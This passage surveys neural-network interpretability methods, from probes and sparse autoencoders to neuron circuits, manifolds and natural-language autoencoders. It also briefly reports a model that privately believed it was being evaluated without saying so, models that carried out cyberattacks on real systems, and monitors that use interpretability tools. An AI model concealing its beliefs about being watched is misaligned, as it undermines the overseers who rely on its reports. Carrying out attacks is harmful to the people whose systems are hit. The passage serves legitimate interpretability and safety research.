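is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. The usual procedure, logistic regression, turns this sum into a probability with a sigmoid and adjusts $v$ and $b$ to make the correct answers as probable as possible.

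Probes take little compute, and they can find a concept that is spread over hundreds of units. A plain probe works equally well in any set of axes, because rotating $v$ along with the layer leaves every reading the same. Its success is therefore not evidence for or against individual units having meaning.

However, anything that tends to accompany a concept also helps a probe detect it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can detect a concept from these accompanying cues alone. They used a late layer of ResNet-50 with labelled images from Broden, the dataset used in Network Dissection.

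1. Train an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as having one.
3. Train a second probe to separate those 50 false alarms from other images without horses.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with horses and 100 without.

The second probe's training data showed no horses. Across 148 kinds of object, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. When the researchers optimised an image to excite the probe for "car", the result appeared to contain vegetation and stretches of road.

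Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable. If the first probe classified cows as horses, the second would pick up the shape of a large four-legged animal, which is part of what a horse looks like. The set-up also made shortcuts easy to find, because the layer has about 100,000 values per image and each probe had only 100 training images. With so many values, there are many ways to separate the training images perfectly, as every probe did.

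Probes rely less on the background when their labels are more informative, as in Fong and Vedaldi's work, where probes had to match the object's outline. For cars, these probes gave more weight to shiny metal than to roads. Using the same weight at every position in a channel's grid also helped, partly because probes could then not rely on fixed positions. One probe for "building" had relied heavily on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

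A probe's accuracy is weak evidence that its direction represents the concept it is named after. Mislabelling is in one respect a greater risk with directions than with single units, because the researcher chooses the name before finding the direction and may never check what else the direction responds to.

### Dictionaries of directions

Probes can find only concepts that someone has thought of, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a list of concepts to look for. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP units of a one-layer language model. The SAEs' dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 entries most closely.

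Each entry has a direction $d_i$ of length 1 and a strength $f_i(z)$, which the SAE computes from the activation vector. It then rebuilds the vector from the entries:

$$f_i(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(z - b_d) + b_e\big)_i \qquad\qquad \hat{z} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(z)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the matrix $W_e$, the constants $b_d$ and $b_e$, and the directions to make this quantity small, on average:

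$$\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(z)$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

In the two-unit example of handwritten digits, the units had values of 3 and 4 for the 9. A dictionary with one entry per unit can rebuild these values exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. If the dictionary also has an entry along $(0.6, 0.8)$, it can rebuild them from that entry alone with a strength of 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. The objective therefore favours directions that many inputs lie along. It doesn't involve the network's output, so researchers can use that output as a separate check.

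Bricken and colleagues contrasted the dictionary entries with the model's own units, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They argued that the typical entry was interpretable, and that several entries had specific effects on the output but matched no single unit. Results like these led much of the field to study dictionaries instead of neurons.

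They had first tried to build a network whose units were easier to interpret, and gave up partly because of the following argument. Suppose a single unit can only be on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, are each followed by a different word. If the unit fires only in A, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average error of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its error is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The mixed unit therefore gives a lower error, even though the network isn't storing anything in superposition. Real units have graded values and many neighbours, so this doesn't establish how often such mixing occurs, but it gives reason to doubt that making fewer units fire at once will always make them easier to interpret.

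Dictionaries have also found features in image classifiers that no single unit seemed to detect. InceptionV1's early layers contain a family of units that each detect curves at one orientation, but some orientations are missing. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used SAEs to find directions for some of the missing orientations and to split some mixed units into cleaner parts. A list of a layer's units can therefore leave out features. But a curve at an in-between orientation presumably activates the units on either side of it, and a large enough dictionary can assign that combination its own direction. The number of curve detectors in the layer may therefore depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

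### High scores on untrained networks

Activation vectors can have a compact description even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. In some versions, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In others, they replaced all the weights except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter and leave the model. They also used the models as they were before any training.

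A language model wrote descriptions for 100 randomly chosen entries per dictionary, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens had activated the entry. In many settings, random models scored close to trained ones, both on the accuracy of these judgements and on standard measures of how well the SAE rebuilt the vectors. The judgement scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

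That control suggests why the random models did so well. The token "river" enters a random network as the same vector each time, and the random layers seem to preserve enough of it for an SAE to detect. An entry that fires on "river" is easy to describe and predict. Entries from random models did tend to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, at every depth. In trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, but the usual scores don't measure this difference.

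The finding weakens the argument that led researchers to move from units to dictionaries. A dictionary entry for "river" will score higher than a typical unit on a test of readability, whether or not the network uses it. Higher readability therefore can't show that the dictionary has recovered features the network uses.

Bricken and colleagues had made the same check on their one-layer model, and their scores clearly separated trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for the random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The 2023 result may well be right about its small model, but making the same argument for a large model requires a comparison with random networks and evidence about what the entries do.

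### Tracing circuits through MLP units

Another way to compare units with dictionary entries is to count how many of each are needed to account for a model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 MLP units, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that produce a model's behaviour on a particular task.

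The main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have". Each sentence is paired with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural. For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

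1. Run the model on both sentences of a pair and record how much each unit's value changes.
2. Multiply that change by the rate at which the unit affects $m$, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one.
3. Average the products over the training pairs, and keep the units with the highest results as the circuit $C$.
4. Set every other unit to its average value, run the test sentences and measure $m$ again.

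Two measures describe the result. If $m(M)$ is the value for the whole model and $m(\varnothing)$ the value with every unit at its average, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\bar{C})$ is the value when the circuit's units are at their averages and all the others work normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, somewhat confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole model and 0 with every unit at its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model without the circuit gives 0.4, the completeness is 0.1, so the circuit has missed little. Checking both guards against the redundancy that can hide a unit's role when someone removes it alone.

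Earlier work usually found that circuits of neurons needed far more parts than circuits of SAE entries. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by making two changes.

Earlier comparisons used the output of an MLP layer, after its second linear map, so their coordinates were those of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units themselves, just before that map, and found circuits about 100 times smaller. The theory of privileged bases would predict this difference, and it means that part of the case against neurons rested on measurements of the wrong coordinates.

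The second change was a better estimate for step 2, called RelP, which takes one backward pass through the model. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two sentences, and took ten passes here. RelP holds parts of each nonlinear step constant at their current values, so that credit passes back through the model as if it were linear. For example, the function SiLU multiplies a number by its sigmoid, and RelP treats the sigmoid as fixed. It also fixes attention weights and the divisors in normalisation steps. Where a unit multiplies two quantities, ordinary gradients would credit each one with the whole product, so RelP halves the credit. These simplifications are used only to choose the units, and the tests run on the unmodified model.

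With both changes, about 200 units gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE circuits. The hidden units kept their advantage when the researchers searched with single sentences instead of pairs, and experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions. Arora and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and that using them avoids both training a second network and reconstruction error.

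The claim has limits. The rival dictionaries described the outputs of the MLP and attention layers and the residual stream. A dictionary for the hidden units, like the one Bricken and colleagues trained, might have given even smaller circuits. The circuits are also much less sparse in their connections. Starting from the top 1,000 units, it took about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Finally, a small circuit doesn't imply that each unit in it has one meaning, since a unit could help with verb agreement here and do something unrelated in other text.

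A second task asks the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers traced this question in the chat version of Llama and found 257 important units. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had used a learned dictionary to find the same groups in a different model. Multiplying a group's values by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

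Choosing 23 of 257 units by their descriptions makes the circuit look tidier than it is, and Arora and colleagues grant that a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their test of one "say a capital" unit is stronger evidence that a single unit can carry meaning. For most of 50 questions of this kind, rescaling that unit alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. A 2024 project that included two of the same researchers had already generated an automatic description linking the unit to state capitals.

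### Dictionary entries that are really units

Analysing units and analysing dictionaries may be less different than they seem. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a layer's activations. Only a few of a transcoder's entries are active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares the entries of 13 open-source transcoders with the units of the corresponding MLP layers. It counts an entry as a "neuron feature" if the entry's input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same unit.

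Such entries make up a substantial share of the active ones in late layers, and only they have a stable counterpart in the original layer. The others vary more between training runs of the transcoder and stay closer to their random starting values. They also don't match the layer's Jacobian, which describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input.

A transcoder's most reliable entries often duplicate single neurons, so finding them this way takes extra work. The other entries may still be useful, because the model does use structure that no single unit captures, and the paper calls for better ways to attribute that structure. But an entry that changes when someone retrains the transcoder is a poor candidate for a part of the original network.

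### Circles, regions and whole vectors

Analysing a network through units, probes or dictionary entries means assuming that a feature is a single direction and that the value along it gives the feature's strength. Some things a network represents don't fit this assumption.

The days of the week are the standard example. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange them in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like "What day is two days after Monday?", since intervening on the circle changed the answers. In an idealised circle, consecutive days are about 51 degrees apart. The table gives each day's position along one direction, the horizontal axis.

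| Day | Angle | Reading along the horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading along this direction. Tilting the direction would give each day a different reading, but moving on by one day would still raise the reading at some points in the week and lower it at others. In the plane, moving on by one day is always a turn of about 51 degrees. A dictionary could have a separate entry for each day and identify every day correctly, but the seven labels wouldn't show the circular arrangement that makes the arithmetic work. Curved arrangements like this are called manifolds. Curve orientation in InceptionV1 is a natural candidate for another.

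Finding a manifold is harder than ranking inputs along a direction, because the researcher has to guess which directions belong together and what shape to look for. Analyses of units and of manifolds may also describe the same computation. For instance, the 28 Llama neurons that add both numbers and weekdays could be responding to positions on a circle, though this is speculation.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes studying regions of input space called polytopes. In a network with rectifiers, each unit is either on or off for a given input. All the inputs that switch on the same set of units form a polytope, a region with flat sides, within which the network computes a single linear function plus a constant.

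Suppose the strength of some feature is $s$, and the next layer computes

$$y = \max(s - 1, 0) - 2\max(s - 2, 0)$$

Raising $s$ from 0 to 1 leaves $y$ at 0. Raising $s$ from 1 to 2 increases $y$ to 1, and raising it from 2 to 3 brings $y$ back to 0. Someone who knew only the feature's direction, and had tested it between 1 and 2, would expect raising $s$ to 3 to double the effect, but it cancels the effect instead. This may be one reason strong boosts to a unit sometimes have odd side effects. The drawback of polytopes is that there can be so many of them, since 100 units have up to $2^{100}$ on–off patterns. Researchers have to group the regions, which brings back the problem of deciding which ones belong together.

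A newer method describes an entire activation vector in words instead of splitting it into parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of the language model turns a residual-stream vector into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt vector match the original more closely. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and other methods supported this finding.

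Such a description can express combinations that no label for a single unit would cover. But the training does not directly reward truth or readability, and a fluent sentence about a vector may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The description also does not show which parts of the network produced the vector.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Researchers looked for the right parts mainly because they hoped to explain a network completely. Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much of the work on superposition and dictionaries, moved away from that goal over the year before December 2026. The team described the change on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within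 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

Part of the reason is urgency. Recent models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Models have also seriously misbehaved, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to serve as a main safeguard.

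Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can measure. Neither decision is evidence that single units lack meaning. Both teams had pressing practical needs. The Anthropic update also appeared less than two weeks after Shone and Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published their case for returning to neurons.

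### Which object suits which purpose

A probe or another trained classifier is the natural choice for detecting a known concept when labelled examples are available. The neurons Shone and Dunlap studied usually detected harmful text less well than such classifiers. The test set should include cases where the concept appears without the things that usually accompany it, such as cars indoors, because a car probe that relies on roads can still score well on ordinary test data.

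Steering results give more support to analysing single units. Shone and Dunlap report that adding a well-chosen neuron's output vector changes a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, and requires no training.

Units have an advantage for comparing two versions of a model. Further training changes a network's weights but keeps the same units, so a researcher can compare each neuron before and after, while a dictionary may no longer fit the new version. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to help find hidden behaviours that further training had added to models. They also examined "unlearning", which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

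When nobody knows which concept to look for, dictionaries and text descriptions can turn up candidates that a list of concepts would leave out. These candidates need to be confirmed by an intervention or by a method that doesn't share their training. Someone who wants to explain a particular computation in a language model can reasonably start with the MLP units, since they are already in the model and a few hundred may be enough. If the units respond to neighbouring values of one quantity, such as successive days or orientations, the next step is to look for the curve on which those values lie.
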